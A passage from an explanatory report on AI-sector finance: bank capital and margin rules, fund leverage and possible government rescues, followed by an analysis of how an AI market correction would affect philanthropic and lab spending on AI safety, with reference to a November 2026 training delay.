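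The Bank of England can already order banks to hold extra capital against home loans, commercial property loans and loans to other financial firms. This power would probably cover loans for data-center buildings and loans to private credit funds, but not ordinary loans to hyperscalers. The capital changes that the Bank announced six weeks after the IMF's call included no requirement specific to AI.

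One obstacle is deciding what counts as an AI loan. A charge on all lending to AI companies would treat Microsoft, one of the world's safest borrowers, the same as CoreWeave, a riskier one. The Federal Reserve's count of AI exposure includes electricity companies, which could sell power to other customers if data centers closed. A narrower charge could apply only to loans that depend on AI revenue for repayment, such as those secured on chips.

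### Margin rules

The margin requirement on loans secured by bonds is usually called a haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund can own bonds worth 50 times its capital, and with no haircut it can borrow without limit.

A minimum haircut also makes margin calls less abrupt. Suppose a broker's risk model requires a fund to put up 10% of its position in its own money in calm markets and 30% in a panic. A fund with $100 of shares would have to find another $20 just as prices were falling. With a 25% minimum, it would have to find only $5. But the fund could then own at most four times its capital in calm markets, instead of ten times.

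The US Federal Reserve lets brokers lend customers up to 50% of the price of the shares they buy, a limit it hasn't changed since 1974. Hedge funds can get around this limit with total return swaps. US securities rules generally limit new leveraged ETFs to about twice an index's daily return. After the index falls, a 2x fund has to sell half as much as a 3x fund with the same exposure.

The Bank of England has concentrated on hedge funds that borrow against UK government bonds, or gilts. In September 2025 it put forward minimum haircuts and central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and collects margin from both. Some investors replied that haircuts would raise funding costs and make gilts harder to trade. Stephen Blyth, a former trader who sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the UK parliament's Treasury Committee that he would have made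 the same argument when he was a trader but now supported minimum haircuts (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He expected the cost mainly to reduce hedge funds' returns.

Haircuts on gilts would reduce the danger that funds dump government bonds after losing money on AI shares, but they wouldn't limit borrowing against the shares themselves. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the committee in July that he would rather tackle such borrowing through market rules than through bank rules, but he had no finished proposal.

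Funds could also move their borrowing to another country. Bailey, who chairs the FSB, said the same large funds borrow in several government bond markets and that countries still don't share enough data about them. The FSB has published options for limiting nonbank leverage but can't make its members adopt them. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets and fund managers, welcomed the freedom to choose among them, according to Markets Media. That freedom lets each country fit the rules to its own market but also makes it easier for funds to borrow where the rules are most lenient.

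### Rules for funds

Fund rules can slow withdrawals or limit borrowing. The Financial Conduct Authority plans to consult on more tools for retail funds that own assets they can't sell quickly, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *UK EU Investment Management Update September 2026* (2026). One widely used tool weakens the incentive to leave first by charging departing investors for the cost of selling assets. If a fund sells $10 of loans at an 8% discount to pay them, they receive $9.20, and the other investors don't have to cover the missing 80 cents.

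Limits on borrowing vary widely. US law lets BDCs borrow up to $2 for every $1 of investors' money, double the limit before 2018. US private credit funds that raise money only from large investors have no such legal limit. In the European Union, rules that took effect in April 2026 cap a lending fund's exposure at 175% of investors' money if investors can withdraw and 300% if they can't. Existing funds have a transition period. A fund with $250 of loans and $100 of investors' money would break the 175% limit but not the 300% limit.

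A council of US regulators can place a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. No firm had that status at the end of 2025. The power is also poorly suited to AI lending, because it targets individual firms rather than loans spread across dozens of funds that each look harmless.

### Disclosure and system-wide exercises

The Bank of England said in November that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies could meet their future liabilities, Morningstar reported. Listed companies disclose large commitments, but often in separate notes to their accounts. Until 2021, US rules required most of them to put their contractual obligations in one table, sorted by when payments were due. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the table because most of the information appeared elsewhere. Bringing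 the table back, with a list of guarantees and the events that would trigger them, would be cheap and help lenders compare companies.

Such rules mostly don't apply to companies that haven't sold securities to the public. Anthropic disclosed its $895 billion of commitments in a securities filing as it prepared to go public, while OpenAI, which was still private, didn't have to publish an equivalent figure.

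Company accounts also don't show who would bear the losses. The Bank of England's private markets exercise is meant to find this out. The Bank can't force foreign firms to take part, but Nathanaël Benjamin, its executive director for financial stability strategy, told the Treasury Committee that all the major ones had agreed. Randall Kroszner, another member of the Financial Policy Committee, said the exercises also help firms see which trades are crowded. He had told the Treasury Committee in 2023 that the data on private credit didn't exist, and in July 2026 he called the exercise an important first step.

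If the exercise finds a dangerous overlap, the Bank will have few ways to remove it. It can't order a US fund to sell its loans, so it would have to press the UK banks that lend to the fund.

### Why is the Bank of England easing bank capital rules?

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England warned about AI finance and announced the results of a review that would lower some capital requirements. Major UK banks' Tier 1 requirements would fall by about half a percentage point in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). That is about a seventh of the capital the banks lost in the 2025 stress test. For large banks that lend mostly within the UK, the average requirement would fall from 13.6% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

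The Bank of England had already lowered its benchmark for the whole system from about 14% to about 13% in December 2025. It argued that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks mattered less to the system, and that risk measurement had improved (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2025).

Part of the new package corrects a side effect of an earlier reform. Banks face a second requirement, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. When the Bank of England raised its releasable buffer in 2019, it lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate but did not adjust the leverage ratio. This hit domestic mortgage lenders hardest, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). The package would also turn part of the fixed leverage minimum into a buffer that the Bank can release.

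Blyth said academics and bank analysts who responded to the Bank's consultation tended to want banks to hold more capital, not less. Other respondents expected banks to pay out the savings to shareholders instead of lending more. Major UK banks returned £9.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026, and the Bank itself found no evidence that a lack of capital was holding back lending. Its estimate that the reforms could support £175 billion of extra lending is therefore an upper limit rather than a forecast.

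Banks complained that requirements were still too high. MPs relayed a claim that UK banks need 1.9 percentage points more capital than US rivals, but Kroszner said accounting differences make such comparisons unreliable. The Bank refused to go much further, saying deeper cuts "would risk financial instability", according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

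Most of the reduction applies to lending within the UK and has little to do with AI. The leverage changes are harder to reconcile with the Bank's warnings. They could let UK banks with large trading businesses expand by around 5%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). In September the Financial Policy Committee found that this could increase hedge funds' borrowing from prime brokers, which would make losses at the brokers and sharp falls in share prices more likely. Kroszner had told MPs in July that the change was too small to matter. The Bank expects to consult on the change in early 2027, so it still has time to introduce margin rules first.

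### What US regulators changed

On December 5, 2025, two US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, withdrew guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies. They had issued it in 2013 with the Federal Reserve, which did not join the withdrawal. The guidance told banks to be wary of loans that left a company with debt above six times its yearly profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Under that guidance, banks would clearly have had reason to be cautious about lending to the software company in the earlier example, which borrowed more than eight times its profit.

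The two agencies argued that the guidance was too restrictive and had pushed such lending to nonbanks. In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018), Kim, Plosser and Santos found evidence of this shift. After regulators tightened enforcement of the guidance, banks made fewer of these loans and nonbanks made more. The nonbanks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to pay for the new lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

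This is a good argument against a rule that covers only banks' direct loans, but a weaker argument for having no rule, because regulators could also have limited what banks lend to the nonbanks. The withdrawal came just before doubts about software borrowers became widespread in early 2026, and it leaves banks freer to compete for the riskiest buyout loans.

US regulators also relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks from April 2026. The change lowers required Tier 1 capital by less than 2% for the banks' parent companies but by about 28% for some of their bank subsidiaries, according to *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. Other rules still bind the parents, so most of the freed capital can move within a banking group but can't be paid out to shareholders.

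In June 2025, regulators proposed loosening a capital requirement to give banks more room to hold and trade US government bonds. That would help if hedge funds sold bonds to cover losses on AI shares. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the proposal, thought it made the failure of a large bank more likely. A banking group could also use the freed capital to lend more to hedge funds, which would increase the bond sales that the reform is meant to help the market absorb.

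### Would governments rescue AI companies?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a government "backstop" or guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She soon said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one and that the word "backstop" had caused confusion. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major labs and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for US chip factories.

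OpenAI had also asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit makes every project cheaper, while a loan guarantee pays out only when a project fails, so the guarantee gives lenders less reason to check whether the project is sound.

Even a rumored rescue can have this effect. Suppose a lender needs to earn 4% on average, and a borrower has a 10% chance of failing within a year, in which case the lender would recover 40 cents on the dollar. The lender then has to charge about 11.1% interest. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government would repay the principal in full, it can charge about 7.8%. A project that can pay 9% then goes ahead only because the lender thinks a rescue is possible. The expected cost to taxpayers is $3 for each $100 lent, which equals the borrower's average saving in interest.

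Sacks's argument works if one lab fails because of its own mistakes. It works less well in an AI correction, which could cut off funding to all five labs at once, along with their suppliers. The government would then face the failure of an industry and perhaps a recession, and would find it harder to stick to its earlier refusal.

Central banks can rescue a market without rescuing particular companies. In autumn 2022, when pension funds were selling gilts to meet margin calls, the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of them and later sold them at a profit. Bailey said in July that the Bank had more tools of this kind than before and would use them if necessary. But hedge funds that expect such help have a reason to borrow more, which strengthens the case for minimum haircuts.

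Policy support for the wider economy is less certain. Vamvakidis said markets shouldn't count on macroeconomic policy support after an AI correction unless the shock pushed prices down, freeing central banks to act (葛, 2026, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*).

### The case for restraint

In December 2025, Michael Moore, head of the UK private equity trade body, responded to the Bank of England's warnings by saying that private capital had proved resilient through different economic cycles (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending*, 2025). His members would bear much of the cost of new rules. But the Bank also accepts that nonbanks can be better placed than banks to make some risky loans, because their investors usually can't withdraw as quickly as depositors. A limit on banks may make the system safer if it moves a data-center loan to a closed-end fund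 with little debt, but it changes little if the fund borrows from the same banks.

Japan's experience shows that a sector limit can go badly wrong. In 1990 the finance ministry told banks not to let property lending grow faster than their total lending. It exempted nonbank mortgage companies called *jusen*, which borrowed large sums from farm cooperatives and used them for property loans. Land prices then collapsed, and in 1996 the government spent ¥685 billion on closing the *jusen*. The limit is only partly to blame for the collapse, because the Bank of Japan had also raised interest rates sharply.

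Limits could also slow useful investment, though probably not by much if they are modest. Suppose a fund has borrowed $150 from a bank on top of $100 from investors. If regulators raised the loan's risk weight from 20% to 50%, the bank would need another $3.90 of capital for each $100 lent. If that capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than debt, the fund would pay about 60 cents more interest a year, or 0.6% of its investors' money, which good projects could bear but weak ones might not.

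Limits are more useful the worse a correction would be. In its October 2026 forecasts, the IMF estimated that a retreat from AI investment could lower world output by up to 0.4% by 2028, according to 葛. Strict limits are hard to justify for a loss of that size, but they make more sense as insurance against a much larger one, in which forced sales and failing nonbanks add to the damage.

A regulator that doubled margin requirements in December 2026, with the Nasdaq 12% below its peak, might force the sales it wanted to prevent. Announcing the increase a year ahead and exempting existing loans would reduce that danger, but it would also give borrowers a year to borrow as much as they could under the old rules.

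## What would a correction do to spending on AI safety?

AI safety work tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by training models to behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. AI labs, philanthropists and governments pay for it. Much of the labs' and philanthropists' money depends on companies whose value would fall in an AI correction, so their safety spending could fall too. A correction could also slow the development of the systems that safety researchers worry about. Nobody has direct evidence on which effect would be larger, because the labs have not been through a long AI correction since they began spending billions.

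### Who pays for safety work

The labs may well spend the most on safety, but they publish no figures that outsiders can compare. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their computing power and let an auditor check the disclosures. In its made-up example, a lab uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, including safety, and 4% for safeguards that catch misuse. If a lab spent $30 billion a year on computing, each 4% share would cost $1.2 billion.

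Philanthropic money is easier to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Their totals add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Source | Latest figure for AI safety | What the money depends on |
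|---|---|---|
| Labs' own teams | no comparable figures | revenue and new money from investors |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion committed in 2026 | mostly the fortune of a Facebook co-founder |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $250 million expected in 2026 | value of its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $200 million expected in 2026 | gifts from many wealthy donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million in 2026 | fortunes of two technology founders |
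| UK Alignment Project | over £27 million in total | taxes and gifts, some from AI companies |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the expected philanthropic total. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Other counts for 2025 range from $324 million to $409 million, depending on which of its funds they include.

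A commitment can also cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient Giving has promised the research group Redwood more than $70 million over two years and the data provider Epoch AI $68 million over three. By early November, its public database listed only about $287 million of AI-related grants for 2026, partly because it omitted the largest grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution.

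### How much of this money depends on AI prices

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook (now Meta), and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put his fortune at $10 billion, with another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation. They had also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle.

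Moskovitz's remaining stake in Anthropic could be worth much more. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, estimated the whole stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company. If that range is right and later share sales haven't diluted it, the stake was worth $12 billion to $38 billion at the IPO price, possibly more than everything else the couple owns. The estimate is rough, and it isn't clear how much Meta stock they still hold, so outsiders can't calculate how much a correction would cost them.

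Coefficient Giving has reduced this dependence a little. It directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the previous year's total, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. When it invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. The charity then bears the risk that the shares fall.

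The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Because OpenAI's shares are unlisted and have no daily price, the foundation might learn late that its wealth had shrunk. It is also a new funder, and by November 1 it hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. A safety group with grants from both this fund and Coefficient Giving therefore depends on Moskovitz for both.

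Having several funders protects a research group well if one of them changes its priorities, but much less if technology shares fall. FAR.AI, for example, secured over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Schmidt Sciences spends the fortune that Eric Schmidt made at Google.

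Government spending on AI safety is the least exposed to a correction. The UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, a tiny fraction of a public budget of more than £1 trillion. A correction would reduce tax revenue, but any cut to the institute would be a political choice, and ministers could spend more if a frightening incident had set off the correction. The institute's Alignment Project is more exposed because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nvidia has also promised UK researchers computing power it values at $250 million over five years.

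### The gifts that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Safety groups hope for far more money from people who own shares in the labs. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of new charitable assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion. Olson expected the two companies' charitable organizations to become the world's largest (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

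Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October. By the IPO in November, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. If the shares fell 60% below the IPO price, it would be worth $45 billion.

The pledge isn't binding. Anthropic's securities filing describes it as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026). The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year after the IPO to sell shares.

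Anthropic's other charitable plans also depend on its share price. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it adds up to three shares for each one an employee donates. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' gifts and the company's match were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. At $33, which is 60% below the IPO price, they would be worth about $55 billion.

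The fund gains more in a boom than it would from the share price alone, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. If the shares rose from $83 to $124.50, the fund could grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion. If they never reached $124.50, the fund would get no extra shares.

According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A correction before then would reduce the value of shares they couldn't yet sell or donate.

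Only part of this money will go to AI safety, since the likely causes also include global health and animal welfare. If safety gets 5% of the $37 billion a year, it would receive $1.85 billion, roughly what philanthropists already expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A 60% fall would reduce that to about $740 million. A correction could therefore eliminate most of the hoped-for money and still leave safety groups with more than they have now, provided existing donors kept giving. The 5% is only an assumption, and the $1.85 billion and $740 million estimates change in proportion to it.

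### What selling early changes

Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of one lab's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $50 million. If the shares fall 60%, the holding is worth $400 million and the yearly gift drops to $20 million. The donor could have avoided some of this by selling earlier:

| What the donor owned | Yearly gift if AI shares fall 60% | Yearly gift if AI shares triple |
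|---|---|---|
| Only the lab's shares | $20 million | $150 million |
| Half lab shares, half short-term government bonds | $35 million | $100 million |
| S&P 500 fund with half its value in AI shares | $35 million | $100 million |
| Only short-term government bonds | $50 million | $50 million |

In the table, bonds and shares outside AI are assumed to keep their value. A donor who sells lab shares to buy an ordinary index fund removes only half of their exposure to AI, although the fund protects against that lab's failure.

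A donor who sells early misses out on gains if the shares keep rising. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a charity may even want to own shares in the companies whose harms it fights, because the shares pay most when the harm is greatest. This strategy is called mission hedging. If AI companies' shares soar because AI is advancing dangerously fast, a safety donor who owns them has more money when it is needed. The hedge fails if the shares fall because AI has become cheap and widespread, since the danger might then grow while the donor gets poorer.

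An endowment, a fund that invests its money and spends a little each year, can spread the cut over time. Suppose a foundation each year spends 70% of last year's amount plus 30% of what the 5% rule would allow. After the same fall, and with no investment returns, it would give $41 million, then $34 million, then $29 million. Its grantees would have three years to adjust instead of losing 60% at once. But the fund would have about $296 million left after three years, compared with $343 million if the foundation had cut its giving immediately.

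If the foundation had already promised $50 million a year for three years, it would owe $150 million of its remaining $400 million. Existing grantees would still get their money, but much less would be left for new safety groups.

Giving needn't fall as fast as wealth, because some funders have more money than they can give away well. Coefficient Giving described staff time as the main limit on its growth. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A moderate correction might reduce these reserves before it reduced any grants.

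### The collapse of FTX in 2022

The closest precedent is the loss of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on a single company. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February 2022, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, with AI safety among its main interests.

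The FTX Future Fund spent quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the middle of 2022 (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By September 1 it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). About $32 million of the $132 million went to AI safety research, by Longterm Wiki's count.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promises. Researchers had already made plans around the money, and one, Korbinian Kettnaker, had to leave a PhD program at Cambridge, according to PYMNTS (2023). Others tried to return what they had received, because FTX's creditors might demand it back.

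The amount that grantees lost is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* mentions about $160 million of unpaid grants, but that is the total the fund had awarded by September, some of which it had already paid, so the true loss was probably smaller.

Other funders replaced only part of it. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply, but it promised nothing and expected to turn down some of them, possibly a sizeable fraction. It later reported $753,162 of support for individuals who had to change their career plans, but it listed its grants to organizations separately, so the total it replaced isn't clear.

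Meta's shares fell 64% in 2022, and that November Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future, which included AI safety. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) cited the fall in Meta's shares as one reason for raising the standard that grants had to meet. The pause ended in January 2023. Crypto and technology shares had fallen together, so Open Philanthropy had to cut back just as another funder disappeared.

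This pause is a better guide to an AI correction than the FTX collapse. FTX's customers and creditors had claims on its money because Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, whereas nobody can reclaim a gift just because the donor's shares later fell. A donor who loses 60% of their wealth can still pay some grants. But the pause lasted only about three months and followed a fall in one company's shares, which soon recovered. A long slump in AI shares would reduce the wealth of Moskovitz, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff at the same time.

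Safety groups may be more vulnerable in 2027 than they were in 2022 because they have grown so much. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to expand before the new donors arrive, arguing that organizations need time to hire and plan. That is a sensible way to prepare for a large increase in funding, but it leaves the groups with larger payrolls if the money doesn't come.

### Why a correction could make AI less safe

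A lab that has to cut costs may cut safety staff first, because they don't bring in revenue directly. An earlier downturn in technology shares provides a little evidence for this. In early 2023 Microsoft dismissed its AI ethics and society team, which had about seven people left, as part of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. This is one case, and AI labs today may value safety staff more because customers and regulators ask about their work.

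In a crisis, labs can't save money quickly by renting fewer chips, because their contracts commit them to paying suppliers for years ahead. They can instead lay off staff, delay research that doesn't support a product, or release a model earlier to bring in money.

Suppose a lab spends $1.5 billion a month more than it earns and has $30 billion in cash, enough for 20 months. A new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month. If the lab delays the model by six weeks to test it further, it gives up about $1.5 billion, enough to cover one month of losses. If investors had stopped funding the lab and it had only $3 billion left, the same delay would cost it the equivalent of half its remaining cash.

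A correction would also hurt safety groups outside the labs. They review the labs' work, and some provide evidence that governments use to write rules. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the independent safety organizations it funds clearly would not exist without philanthropy. If their donors and the labs' safety teams both had less money, fewer people would be checking the labs' work for mistakes.

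### Why it could make AI safer

Labs need a lot of capital to train larger models, so their progress could slow if investors lose faith in AI. Researchers would then have more time to understand existing models, and governments would have more time to write rules. With fewer competitors, labs might also feel less pressure to release models early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial competition can lower companies' standards, but he thought labs can also push one another to raise them.

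A correction would also make safety research cheaper. If AI salaries fell by a fifth and the price of computing power halved, a group that now spends $10 million a year on each could do the same work for $13 million, so it could lose 35% of its funding without doing less. Governments would benefit as well, because their AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff, according to Berger.

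A correction might not ease the race between the US and China. Amodei wrote that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a correction slowed US labs by a year while Chinese companies kept their funding, the US would lose its lead, and its labs might be less willing to spend time on safety. A correction in both countries would avoid this, but Chinese labs have different investors and a government that might support them.

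Competition could also get worse among the surviving US labs. Several labs can raise money at the same time in a boom, but in a slump each might need its next product to succeed in order to survive. Some industries have become more reckless as they shrank and others more careful, so general arguments about competition aren't enough to predict which would happen here.

### The share that goes to safety

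Cheaper computing and slower progress matter less if safety's share of a lab's budget changes. To separate these effects, suppose a lab uses 64 units of computing power a month to make models more capable and 4 units for safety research, and that it reaches a dangerous level of capability after 12 months, when it has used 768 units on capability work.

| After the correction | Capabilities units a month | Safety units a month | Months until the dangerous level | Safety units used by then |
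|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Everything cut by 30% | 44.8 | 2.8 | 17.1 | 48 |
| Capabilities cut by 30%, safety by half | 44.8 | 2 | 17.1 | 34 |
| Capabilities cut by 30%, safety protected | 44.8 | 4 | 17.1 | 69 |
| Capabilities protected, safety halved | 64 | 2 | 12 | 24 |

If the lab cuts everything by the same proportion, it gains five months but does no more safety research before the dangerous level than it would have done without a correction. In general,

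safety work done in time = capabilities work needed × (safety units / capabilities units)

Only the ratio of safety to capabilities research matters in this model, regardless of the total budget. A correction therefore helps only if labs cut capabilities research by a larger percentage than safety research.

The model leaves out reasons why time itself is useful. Lawmakers, auditors and independent researchers keep working during the extra five months, and some experiments can't be sped up with more computing power. It also leaves out the concern that progress may not slow in proportion to spending, because AI systems now do part of the research. Labs don't publish the ratio now, so there is no direct evidence on how they would change it.

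### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic has recently tested how much a slowdown costs. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

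The delay wasn't a response to an incident or a lack of money. Anthropic had completed its IPO less than two weeks earlier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors clearly didn't treat a short delay as a disaster. This is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay at a lab that is running out of cash.

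One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doubted that the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the gap for the later stages of training, as part of a normal cycle. Another commenter thought the delay was real and wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, the delay both slowed the total and raised safety's share, the combination that helps most in the simple model.

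Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the model slightly understated how far they would be pushed back. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep finding better training methods and use them when pretraining starts.

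The same group's model suggests that restricting research gains more time than postponing a training run. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Larsen and Dean estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

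| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Until what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in research | about 2 weeks | full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in research | 37 days | superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using each new model in research | 126 days | superintelligence |
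| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing power | about a year | rapid, AI-driven progress |

In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap would cut capabilities research by about three-quarters, from 64% of the lab's computing power to 15%. A correction would have to be very severe to do the same. If investors refused to fund new data centers, the existing ones would keep running, and a lab could still use them for research. It might even do more research on them if it had fewer paying customers. But a lab that went bankrupt, or had to give back rented chips, would lose far more research capacity than Anthropic gave up in its delay.

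The estimates all rely on the same group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also measure deliberate slowdowns at labs that still have plenty of money, and none simulates an AI correction. They are good evidence against the claim that any pause in spending gains an equal amount of time, but weak evidence about how much time a large and lasting funding cut would gain.

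The timing of a correction may matter more than the size of the cut to safety spending. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027. Investors who lost confidence that year would mostly cancel data centers due to open in 2028 or later, such as the later phases of OpenAI's Ohio campus. If the forecast is right, a correction would take money from safety groups before it slowed the labs much. If such systems are ten years away, canceling a generation of data centers could delay them considerably, and donors would have time to recover.

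Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies need to spend the time gained from slowing down on "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing. Anthropic chose its delay and had the money to assign staff to security and alignment. A lab that slowed down because its investors had left would be under pressure to have those staff work on whatever it could sell soonest.
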